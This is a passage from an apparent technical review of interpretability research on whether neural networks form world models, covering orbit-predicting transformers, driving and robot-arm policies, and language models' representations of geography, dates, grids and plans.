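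In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for Kepler's quantities directly. They first found a problem with the original network's input. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random list of activations, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. After training, a linear probe of these lists recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues consider this fatal, because calculating the force requires an accurate distance. But they probed only the input lists, and a network that predicts positions so accurately may compute a better map in later layers.

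They then trained new transformers that received coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise during training to stop small errors from building up, and varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can use.

| Context length | Ellipse (R² of linear probes) | Force (R² of linear probes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

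The network represented the shape and direction of the ellipse almost perfectly when its input was a long history of positions, but represented the force instead when its input was only two. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and approximate velocity. The longer history also made predictions more accurate, since fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction would therefore favour Kepler's model.

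The result doesn't show that the original network is Keplerian, because the new ones had different inputs and every orbit had the same central mass. The probes for force may also have had some help. Over short time steps, a planet's acceleration is roughly

(rₜ₊₁ − 2rₜ + rₜ₋₁)/Δt²

where rₜ is its position at step t and Δt is the length of a step. A linear probe can estimate this from any layer that contains the last two positions and the predicted next one, even if the network never computed a force. Liu and colleagues also did not edit the activations, so we know what their networks represent but not what they use.

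Knocking a planet onto a new path halfway through a trajectory could help to distinguish the two models. A network that calculates forces from the last two positions should follow the new path almost immediately, while one that fits a single ellipse to the whole history should make errors because the earlier points belong to the old path. Researchers could also edit the encoded ellipse and see whether the predicted path changes to match. According to IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, researchers have already used two correlational and two causal criteria on a simpler system, showing that transformers trained on oscillators compute the matrix exponential, a standard method for solving an oscillator's equations of motion.

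In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the work, Liu argues that "world models are not unique". People can predict where a ball will land without calculating forces, and when a network has only one task, several models may do it equally well. This seems right, but the models are equal only on that task, since Newton's law still applies to a planet pulled by two stars and Kepler's ellipses don't.

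### Knowledge that fine-tuning does not reach

The inductive bias probe assumes that fine-tuning builds on what a network has already learned. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) tested this assumption with transformers trained on geometry questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or the angle formed by three. The questions identified each city only by a code number. A network trained on all seven types of question developed activations that resembled a world map.

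Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on questions about them. After training on questions about angles, the network could also use the new cities in other types of question, but after training on questions about distances it could not. In further tests with two types of question at a time, if one type was distance, a probe that located ordinary cities accurately made errors nearly ten times larger on the new ones. A network that had the new cities in its original training placed them as well as any others, so the locations themselves were not the problem. Fine-tuning had apparently stored the new cities outside the shared map.

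The same could have happened when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their orbit network on forces. One of their side experiments shows that a model can contain knowledge that it doesn't use. They gave three language models from 2025 the coordinates of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training data certainly covered Newton's law.

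This distinction makes little practical difference to someone who plans to fine-tune a network, because knowledge that fine-tuning cannot reach won't help them. Vafa and colleagues say explicitly that they are testing the network as a learner. But a failure to adapt is inconclusive about what the network contains unless someone also examines its activations.

### Changing the network or its training

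Giving a network more of the physics helps. Vafa and colleagues point to an earlier network that recovered the law of gravity from orbits, with Newton's laws of motion built in by its designers. Limiting the context to two positions gives a network much less help, but the people who chose that limit still knew what they were looking for.

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept next-token prediction but changed other parts of the training and the network. Training some networks to also predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, reduced the average squared error of their forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14 (in squared units of the Earth's distance from the sun). All three training runs improved, though by very different amounts. A network with an added component that compares the positions and movements of pairs of bodies had an even lower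 error of 0.06.

The networks' force predictions improved much less. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned the networks with 25 true force values per orbit and measured how well the predicted directions matched the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle. The plain network scored 0.34. The best network scored 0.54, or about 57 degrees off, which is still low for a simple task, since the force always points at the star. This network received positions relative to the star and had an extra training target about how its activations change over time. A different network made the best forecasts. The comparison used only one training run per network and did not test whether the predicted force grows with mass as it should.

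Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, because Newton's laws still apply to chaotic motion, which ellipses can't describe. In a small test of this general idea, *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) found that when transformers were trained on more tasks, linear probes could better predict the answers to new tasks from their activations. However, learning a new task from a few examples worked best when the original training had included a closely related task. If orbit networks behave the same way, more variety may help them learn forces mainly when some of the added tasks depend on forces.

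## Driving policies and robot-arm policies

Networks that control vehicles and robot arms are the closest successors to Brooks's robots. Like his robot Allen, they turn sensor readings into movement and can sense the world again a moment later instead of predicting it. But a car that reacts only to where other cars are now may brake too late, so safe driving seems to require predicting at least a short time ahead.

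### Where will the other cars be?

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked for such forecasts in three driving networks trained on scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. The first learned to imitate the recorded drivers, and the second learned from reward by driving in a simulator. The third, SMART, is a more advanced imitation model that predicts the paths of many vehicles at once.

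All of these networks receive lists of numbers that describe each nearby vehicle, such as its speed, size and relative coordinates, instead of camera images. They therefore don't have to detect the other vehicles, but they may still have to infer where those vehicles are going.

Jeon and colleagues divided the 100-by-100-metre area around the vehicle into an 8×8 grid. They trained linear probes to identify which cell another car would occupy one, two, three and four seconds later. For example, a car now 8 metres ahead and travelling at 10 metres per second will be 18 metres ahead of the vehicle's current position after one second and 48 metres ahead after four, which is two cells further on.

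The motion of a car at a steady speed is easy to extrapolate, so a probe might do fairly well without any information from the network. The researchers therefore trained the same kind of probe on the raw input and subtracted its score. The table shows the difference in F1 points (on a scale of 0 to 100) for the imitation policy trained on 80,000 scenes and the reward policy trained on 10,000.

| Probe target | Policy | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
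|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other cars | Imitation | 6.1 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Other cars | Reward | 5.6 | 4.7 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Own vehicle | Imitation | 17.0 | 21.5 | 18.9 | 18.0 |
| Own vehicle | Reward | 28.9 | 31.9 | 33.9 | 27.7 |

Both networks represent the future position of the vehicle they drive much better than those of other cars. In the imitation policy, the full F1 score was above 50 for the policy's own vehicle and below 10 for other cars. Among other cars, the gains were larger for those going straight than for those turning, whose paths are harder to extrapolate.

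The reward policy's forecasts got worse as its driving got better. After training on 1,000 scenes, its activations were 6.8 points better than the raw input at predicting other cars four seconds ahead, and it collided with another vehicle in 6.0% of test runs. After 10,000 scenes, the advantage had disappeared, but the collision rate had fallen to 2.3%. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the network increasingly concentrates on its own plan. This probably fits Brooks's view, since a driver who checks the road ten times a second has little use for a four-second forecast. However, the probes would miss a forecast stored in other terms, such as the time until a collision, as the early Othello probes missed a board stored as "mine" and "yours".

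### Collisions and empty roads

Most nearby cars pose no danger, so a good driver needs to pick out the few that do. With more training data, both policies' activations became more informative about cars that would be close to the vehicle a second later, but they were not clearly more informative about approaching cars than about cars moving away.

Jeon and colleagues also examined runs that ended in a collision, comparing the probe's output shortly before the crash with its average over whole runs. In the imitation policy, the colliding car stood out clearly only in the last 10 steps, or one second, which they consider too late to avoid the crash. The reward policy showed a similar pattern, but with much less data because it rarely crashed.

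These runs are a biased sample, because a policy that recognizes a dangerous car early will usually avoid the crash. The result therefore shows how forecasts fail, but not whether the network forecasts danger in runs that don't end in a crash. Comparing crashes with near misses would help, and would also show whether such a probe could serve as a crash warning.

When the researchers removed all the other vehicles from 10,000 test scenes, both policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals. This failure is more surprising, because driving on an empty road should be easier. Performance dropped less for policies trained on more data. Jeon and colleagues attribute the drop to the recordings, which nearly always contain several vehicles. The policies may have learned to use traffic as a cue for more than avoiding collisions, perhaps including where the road goes.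 If they relied on a separate and accurate model of the road, removing the traffic should not have made their driving worse.

### Changing a forecast inside the network

To find out whether the networks use their forecasts, Jeon and colleagues adapted the method that Bush and colleagues had used to steer the Sokoban agent. They edited the early-layer activations g that belong to one other car:

g′ = g + α(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)/4

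Here w₁ to w₄ are the probe's directions for the cells where the researchers wanted the network to expect that car after one, two, three and four seconds, and α sets the strength of the edit. They then used a separate probe to read the vehicle's own plan. In some scenes they changed the other car's forecast path, for instance to block the vehicle's route, and in others they corrected a mistaken forecast.

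| Policy | Plan changed after a new path | Plan changed after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reward | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The imitation policy planned a different route in 20 of the 23 scenes designed to make it do so, but it planned to speed up in only 4 of the 15 scenes where the edit should have cleared the way. This suggests that the forecast influences some parts of the plan more than others.

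The totals, all a little over 60%, are hard to interpret without a success rate for random edits. Jeon and colleagues show a few examples in which a random forecast left the plan unchanged or made it zigzag but do not report how often this happened. In the Sokoban experiments, random edits succeeded about 30% of the time on several measures.

The researchers also measured how the edits changed the decoded plan rather than how they changed the driving. The decoded plan can change while the steering stays the same, just as the board decoded from the last layers of the chess models could change without changing the move. The experiments are reasonable evidence that forecasts of other cars influence something later in the network, but they do not show that the vehicle would have avoided a collision.

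### State transitions in OpenVLA

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate". Engineers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. OpenVLA, which has seven billion weights, expresses each movement as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T add an action expert, which generates a short sequence of movements at once. Researchers mostly test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

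Because the camera shows the scene, finding the current state in such a model would not be surprising. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, therefore looked for state transitions. They represented each camera image by its embedding e, the activations into which the model first converts the image, averaged over all parts of the picture. The probes had to predict how the embedding would change over the next K steps:

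Δe = e(t + K) − e(t)

The best probes, using activations from the middle of the network, explained 9% to 18% of the variation one step ahead and 52% to 67% thirty steps ahead, depending on the set of tasks. Probes that received only the current embedding did worse. An early version of OpenVLA showed little sign of the same ability.

Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an implicit world model. Their study is only correlational because they never edited the activations, though they argue that the comparison with embeddings establishes a causal link.

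The information may not amount to a model of transitions either. OpenVLA's activations must at some point represent the movement it is about to make. If the model is about to move the arm left, a probe that reads this can predict that the arm will appear further left in the next image, even if the model represents nothing about the consequences. The same problem arose with the Sokoban agent, whose plan covered only the moves it was going to make. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to keep the image fixed, change the intended movement and see whether the model's expected outcome changes correctly.

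OpenVLA learned by imitation, although the paper also describes it as a product of policy-based reinforcement learning, which could suggest that it learned by trial and error. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) describes such models, including OpenVLA, as trained to copy expert robot movements. In their own background section, Molinari and colleagues call this method behavioural cloning and count it as a special case of policy-based learning. Their result is therefore not evidence about whether learning from reward produces world models.

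### Steering speed and height

Häon and colleagues edited activations. They looked for units that promote particular words in the model's vocabulary, and grouped those associated with ideas such as "fast", "slow" and "up". When they switched on the "fast" group in OpenVLA, the simulated arm's movements were on average 28% larger than when they switched on the "slow" group.

Häon and colleagues had mixed results on a real arm controlled by π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5. The "low" edit produced the lowest paths and the "slow" edit the slowest movements, but the "high" and "fast" edits produced movements much like those of the unedited model. They suggest that the model may already treat its normal movements as high and fast. The speed result is also limited because the robot carried out only the unedited movements, and the researchers calculated what the edited model would have done.

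Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, found what to edit in a different way. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a larger set, intended to separate features that superposition has mixed together. The researchers selected features whose activity changed at important moments, such as when the arm grasped or released an object. They then set one feature at a time to zero and measured how often the robot completed its task.

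| Part of the model | No edit | Selected feature removed | Random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

Removing single features from π0.5's backbone, the part that processes images and language, had almost no effect, perhaps because the backbone stores the same information in several features. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports similar redundancy in five vision-language-action models, where removing one feature made no difference in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task tested.

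The collapse of the action expert is not very informative, because removing almost any highly active feature stopped the robot from working. In a further test, removing the selected features hurt other tasks about as much as the tasks the researchers had selected them for. These features may be involved in every movement.

Small increases are more informative because the robot still works. Jin and colleagues made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on one task by amplifying one feature in the action expert, and another feature added 7.2 centimetres on a second task. The robot succeeded in all 50 trials. However, the feature that worked on the first task came from the random comparison group, so the selection method had not identified it. Jin and colleagues also tried to steer a real robot that had to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing features in a late layer kept the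 arm further from the chips named in the instruction, but they could not reliably control which colour it approached.

These edits change how the robot moves, which doesn't require a model of its surroundings, just as a person can walk faster without knowing anything about the room. According to Grant and colleagues, other groups have used edits to change which object π0.5 picks up. That is closer to evidence of a world model, though choosing an object is not the same as representing where it is.

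### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues tested whether these models locate objects or replay memorized movements. They recorded a model's activations during one task, then inserted them at every step while the model was given a different scene and instructions for a different task. They reasoned that the robot should look for the cup in the new scene if the activations represented something like "pick up the cup", and repeat the old movements if the activations represented a memorized path.

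In π0.5, the robot's movements matched the old task more closely than the new one in 99.6% of cases, and it completed the new task in only 2.6%. The movements were closer to the old task in 57.0% of cases in GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% in SmolVLA, a smaller model. Neither of these two models ever completed the new task, so the insertion often disrupted their old behaviour without reliably replacing it.

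The effect also appeared on a real arm controlled by π0.5. When activations recorded during block stacking were inserted, the arm reached for the blocks in 26 of 26 trials, although its instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. The reverse worked in 18 of 26 trials. Random edits of the same size worked in 1 of 48. When the original object was moved 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, even when there was nothing there to grasp.

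Grant and colleagues conclude that the models use motor programs tied to fixed coordinates. They think this explains why such models often fail when someone moves an object slightly. In benchmark results they cite, changing the objects' positions reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero and π0.5's to 38% at best.

The experiment doesn't rule out that the network represents where objects are. Grant and colleagues inserted the activations into the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, where the network has probably worked out most of the movement already. Replacing the movement at that point would send the arm to the old position even if the network had located every object perfectly. More importantly, without the inserted activations, the same policy found the object after the researchers had moved it, so it must have used some information about the object's current position. The experiment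 shows that this information no longer matters in the last two layers, but not how the network represents it before then.

Researchers could adapt the teleportation test from the Manhattan taxi model to π0.5. They would find the activations that encode a cup's position, change them to encode a place ten centimetres to the left, and leave the camera image unchanged. If the arm reaches to the left, the policy is using that representation. If the arm also moves around the new position when carrying something else, both behaviours share the same representation, which would make it central in Brooks's sense.

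### Instructions that the model encodes but ignores

The same models also show that a successful probe can reveal little about behaviour. In Grant and colleagues' tests, linear probes on the late layers identified the type of instruction a model had received with over 99% accuracy. Yet when π0.5 was instructed not to do a task, it did it in 96.7% of 30 trials. The models tended to depend on the instruction only when the scene left the goal unclear. With no instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the scene made the goal fairly obvious, and from 92.6% to 5.8% where several goals were possible.

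Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, traced the influence of instructions through the action-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered an instruction, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see where the change mattered. Swapping directions, such as "left" for "right", strongly affected both models, while naming an object that was not in the scene had comparatively little effect. But they did not run a robot. They compared the predicted movements with a recorded demonstration of the original task, so a model that followed the altered instruction perfectly would score badly. The study therefore shows where language affects movement, but not whether the model interprets it correctly.

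### Why robotics groups are adding prediction

Some researchers look for implicit forecasts in these policies, while others no longer rely on them and build systems that predict future states explicitly. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) survey the rapidly growing number of such systems in *World Model for Robot Learning*. They attribute the growth to the weaknesses of purely reactive policies, which struggle with long tasks and with small errors that build up over time.

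A robot can use predictions of future states to choose its next movement, or engineers can use them as a simulator for training and testing policies. Early systems often generated video of the expected future, which is slow and wastes computation on details such as lighting and texture. Two systems from 2026 predict a compact summary of the future image instead.

*PLaW-VLA* (2026) describes a policy that predicts these summaries from recent observations and the instruction, and uses them to generate movements. Its predictive part first learns from videos of people and robots, without separate data on their movements. In *LaWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the policy first chooses an abstract action, a short code that stands for a change in the scene. A learned model predicts how the scene will look after that change, and the action expert then computes the movements that should produce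 it.

Both papers compare their systems with π0.5, which has no such component. RoboTwin is a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots.

| System | Test | π0.5 | With explicit prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLaW-VLA | LIBERO | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| PLaW-VLA | RoboTwin, randomized scenes | 76.8% | 83.2% |
| PLaW-VLA | RoboTwin, longest tasks in randomized scenes | 67.4% | 79.2% |
| LaWAM | LIBERO | 96.9% | 98.6% |
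| LaWAM | RoboTwin, clean scenes | 82.7% | 92.6% |
| LaWAM | RoboTwin, randomized scenes | 76.8% | 89.8% |

The gains are small on LIBERO, where π0.5 already succeeds almost every time, and larger on RoboTwin. PLaW-VLA's gains are largest on long tasks in varied scenes, where we expect prediction to help most.

On real robots, Chen and colleagues' system beat π0.5 on picking up objects, opening a drawer and folding a towel, but each time by only two successes out of 30. The difference was clearer on a long table-clearing task, where it succeeded in 42% of 50 trials, compared with 28% for π0.5.

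### What the gains show about implicit models

The improvement from adding a world model doesn't show that π0.5 has no useful one of its own, because PLaW-VLA differs from π0.5 in more than prediction. PLaW-VLA also receives a history of past observations, which would help any policy keep track of a long task. Chen and colleagues trained its predictive part on additional video, about 3,000 hours of robots and 1,500 hours of people. The comparison with π0.5 measures the combined effect of all these differences.

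Explicit prediction doesn't guarantee better results either. Chen and colleagues tested two other systems that learn to predict future video. Fast-WAM did worse than π0.5 on every real-robot task. LingBot-VA did slightly better than π0.5 at opening the drawer (83.3% against 80.0%) but worse at picking up objects, and it never folded the towel successfully.

Even a large gain in success rate from prediction alone would not show whether π0.5 has no forecast, has one that is too inaccurate for long tasks, or has a good one that its action expert does not use. The last case would resemble the models trained on the shortest taxi routes, which encoded their position but made little use of it. To distinguish between these cases, researchers could start by training probes to read PLaW-VLA's future summaries from π0.5's activations, with the raw-input baseline that Jeon and colleagues used, and then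 edit whatever they find.

Not all of the new components meet the stricter definition of a world model. PLaW-VLA predicts the future from past observations and the task, without taking the robot's upcoming movements as input, so it forecasts how the task is likely to continue but not what would happen if the robot moved differently. Such a system can still qualify under Hou and colleagues' broader definition, which counts instructions as a kind of action. Chen and colleagues' model comes closer to a transition function because its prediction depends on the abstract action, but the policy generates only one such action at a time and does not compare alternatives.

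Fast-WAM's results in simulation suggest that the distinction between explicit and implicit prediction may not be very sharp. Chen and colleagues describe it as one of the systems that save time by giving predicted futures a smaller role while the robot is acting. On RoboTwin it still succeeded in 92.0% of trials in clean scenes and 90.5% in randomized ones, about the same as their own system. The comparison is uncertain because Fast-WAM did poorly on real robots and is more than twice as large as their system. But if learning to predict helps even when the robot makes little use of predictions while acting, part of the benefit may come from how that training changes the rest of the network. Training an explicit world model would then also be a way to produce an implicit one.

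## General-purpose language models

An Othello or taxi model learns from one kind of record, so researchers know which state to look for inside it. A general-purpose language model learns from a large share of all available text, and no single list of variables describes everything people write about. Researchers have therefore chosen domains where they know the right answers, starting with geography and history.

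### Places and dates in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, people and works through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They saved the activations at the last token of each name and trained linear probes on them to recover the latitude and longitude of each place and a date for each person or work. The table shows how much of the variation the probes explained (R²) for names held out of training.

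| What the probe recovers | Names | Llama-2, 7 billion | Llama-2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Location, places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Location, places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
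| Publication date, news headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Probes trained without one type of place, such as natural landmarks, could still locate places of that type fairly well, so the model seems to encode the positions of cities and lakes in much the same way.

But a probe can draw a map from activations that don't contain one, as Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out. Suppose the model records only which country a place is in, using a feature c₁ that is 1 for places in the first country and 0 elsewhere, a feature c₂ for the second country, and so on. A linear probe can then compute

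latitude ≈ ℓ₁c₁ + ℓ₂c₂ + …

where ℓ₁ is the average latitude of the first country, which the probe learned from its own training data. This probe would put Munich and Hamburg at the same point in the middle of Germany, but its map of the world would still look convincing.

To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Chance would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They consider this only weak evidence of a map, because the model could also have features for regions larger than a country.

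They also tested whether the model uses this information. In the smallest model, they found a single unit that tracked release dates. When the model completed sentences saying that a song, film or book was written in "19…", setting this unit to different values could change the predicted decade in all three cases. When they switched off a unit that tracked location, some of the predictions that suffered most were of the word "Europe", for example in a sentence about one of the oldest cities in Europe. These tests show that the model uses some information about time and place, but not that it uses anything like coordinates, since naming the right continent requires only a rough idea of the region.

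### Geography in word associations

The main objection, which Li and colleagues also raised, is that ordinary word statistics already contain rough geography. Places near each other tend to share a language, a currency and a climate, so writers use similar words about them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this. How often two place names appear together depends mainly on the distance between the places, and in simple models of word meaning this alone produces a map. By the same principle, the months form a circle and historical years form a curve. The paper reports that larger language models also show the predicted patterns.

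*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result could be reproduced from word associations. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the averages. A second version used one vector for each Wikipedia article, so that places or people sharing a name have different vectors. The table covers only the names that have all of these vectors.

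| Probe reads from | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Year of death: R² | Year of death: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

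The article vectors match the language model Pythia on places and nearly match Llama-2 on dates, as measured by R². Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison somewhat favours the article vectors, because they come with the right place or person already identified and the data sets were drawn from Wikipedia. R² also gives most weight to the largest errors. The article vectors' median error on places is about twice Pythia's and three times Llama-2's. On dates, it is slightly smaller than Pythia's and about 1.3 times Llama-2's.

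A high R² is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a predictor that always gives the average position of the correct country scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the language models. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every probe did worse than always guessing the average position of the test places.

One of Barenholtz's results is more favourable to the language models. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what was left. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude rose from 0.35 to 0.55, and for longitude from 0.23 to 0.53. The original probe probably made little use of this information because nearly all the variation in its training data was between countries. When Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors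 could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude. Llama-2 therefore contains some geography within countries that the static vectors lack, although richer word associations might still account for it.

The objection does not show that Llama-2 learned nothing, since a city's name does not contain its coordinates. It leaves open whether the model learned positions or only associations that correlate with them. Barenholtz recommends comparing every such result with static vectors on the same items, leaving out whole groups, and including cases in which the words point to the wrong answer. For example, a story could mention a village "as far south of Cairo as Oslo is north of it". Averaging the word vectors would probably place the village between the two cities, but a model that worked out the position would place it near the equator.

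Researchers would also need to edit the location a model represents and check how its answers change. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Meng and colleagues changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then wrote that people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding treats this as preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule is not written out anywhere in the system but corresponds to a structure that causes its behaviour. The edit shows that the model used the new fact, but association could explain the answer, because "Brandenburg Gate" often appears near "Berlin" in text. A better test would be to ask for the compass direction from Prague to the tower, which should change from west to north after the edit.

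### Grids that models learn from a prompt

A language model may also need to represent a new situation, such as the layout of a building described in a prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can form such a representation and then use it.

They assigned 16 or 25 unrelated words to positions on a line or a square grid. For the grids, they generated a long random walk from each word to one of its neighbours and gave the model only the resulting list of words. As the list grew, the activations for neighbouring words became more similar. One way they measured this was

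E = (sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over neighbouring words) / (sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs)

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i. A low value means that neighbours on the grid are also close together in the activations.

Lepori and colleagues then gave two tasks to four open-weight models, three sizes of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2. In the first task, the model had to continue the walk with any word that could legally come next. The models did this reliably when their answer followed directly from the walk. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer, even though the grid was at least as clear in their activations as when the answer followed directly.

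In the second task, the prompt continued with examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The best scores were about 40%, on the four-by-four grid. When the rule moved only one square, a model could score 33% just by naming any neighbour it had seen in the walk. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so learning the rule was not the main difficulty.

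Lepori and colleagues call these representations largely "inert", but they did not edit the activations. They also found that the grid was less clear in the activations for the example words than in those for the same words during the walk. The models may therefore have failed to carry the grid forward to the examples, rather than carrying it forward and not using it. Researchers could test this by copying activations from the walk into the examples and checking whether accuracy improves.

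The tests also included four models from 2025 that write out their reasoning, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of these did fairly well on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these scores are not evidence about current models.

### Planners that know the rules better than the effects

To plan, a model has to represent when each action is possible and what it changes. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) examined both in versions of the language model Gemma 2 that they had fine-tuned on written plans. They used two test environments. In Blocksworld, a robot arm stacks blocks, and it can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block. In Logistics, aeroplanes carry packages between cities.

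The study compared three kinds of training plan: efficient solutions from a conventional planning program, random sequences of valid actions, and random sequences that never returned to an earlier state. The standard versions of the model were given the goal, the starting state and the actions, but not the states in between. These versions solved 97% to 100% of new problems of the sizes used in training.

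The researchers then cut each plan off at a random step and added every possible next action, valid or not. From about the middle layers onwards, linear probes distinguished valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly, with F1 scores close to 1, regardless of which plans the model had been trained on. Other probes predicted each fact about the state after an action separately. In Blocksworld, their predictions were perfect for whether the arm was empty but much less accurate for which block was on which. Emami and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because some facts are rarely true, which gives the probes few positive examples. With that caveat, the models represent whether an action is allowed more clearly than what it does, so they have at most part of a world model in the stronger sense.

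The next table shows how the Blocksworld models behaved. The first column of figures gives the share of plans in which the model assigned every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. The other columns give results on problems with more blocks than the three to five used in training.

| Training plans | All valid actions ranked first | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 10 blocks |
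|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, without repeated states | 36% | 53% | 0% |
| Efficient solutions | 9% | 59% | 6% |

The activations of the model trained on efficient solutions distinguish valid actions from invalid ones, so the 9% doesn't mean that it confuses them. It has learned to give almost all its probability to the action that helps most, which is what a planner should do. The model trained on random plans ranked actions best but never reached the goal in problems with six or more blocks, even though more than half of its plans contained no invalid action. The validity probes also remained accurate on these larger problems. Emami and colleagues did not test whether the models' plans depend on the information the probes recovered.

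### Is anything in these models central?

The layers of a transformer share one list of activations for each token, so that list is a natural place for a world model that many behaviours could use. The list could also hold separate representations for each task.

The best evidence of shared representations comes from models that handle several languages. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared the activations for 5,260 English sentences with those for their Chinese translations. In the middle layers, the activations for a sentence and its translation were more alike than those for two unrelated sentences. When Llama 3, which learned mostly from English, processed Chinese text, its activations after layer 17 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. They became closer to the Chinese word only around layer 31. In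 a model trained mostly on Chinese, the pattern reversed. The researchers found similar sharing for arithmetic, computer code, images and sound. Editing the activations based on English words also changed the output for other kinds of input in predictable ways, so the models use the shared representations.

This supports the claim that a network uses a common format for meanings, which is weaker than the claim that it uses a common model of a situation. A network could represent "eight" the same way in a sentence and in a sum without keeping track of anything in the world. It could also use one format for all its information about a town and still represent the town's location differently in two tasks.

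Global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, describes a more demanding kind of centrality. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a limited-capacity store that broadcasts it for many specialized processes to use. Researchers can look for this arrangement in a network without deciding whether the network is conscious.

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, devised a test of whether a network really uses a workspace in this way. They built a small language model in which one module had access to who was holding each object and another to where each person was. The modules could communicate only through a shared broadcast. Suppose that Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers copied the first module's message from the second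 story into the first and asked where the football was. There are three informative answers:

- "Room" means that the second module ignored the message.
- "Kitchen" means that the message already contained the final answer and the second module passed it on.
- "Hospital" means that the second module took Bill's name from the message and looked up his location in its own memory.

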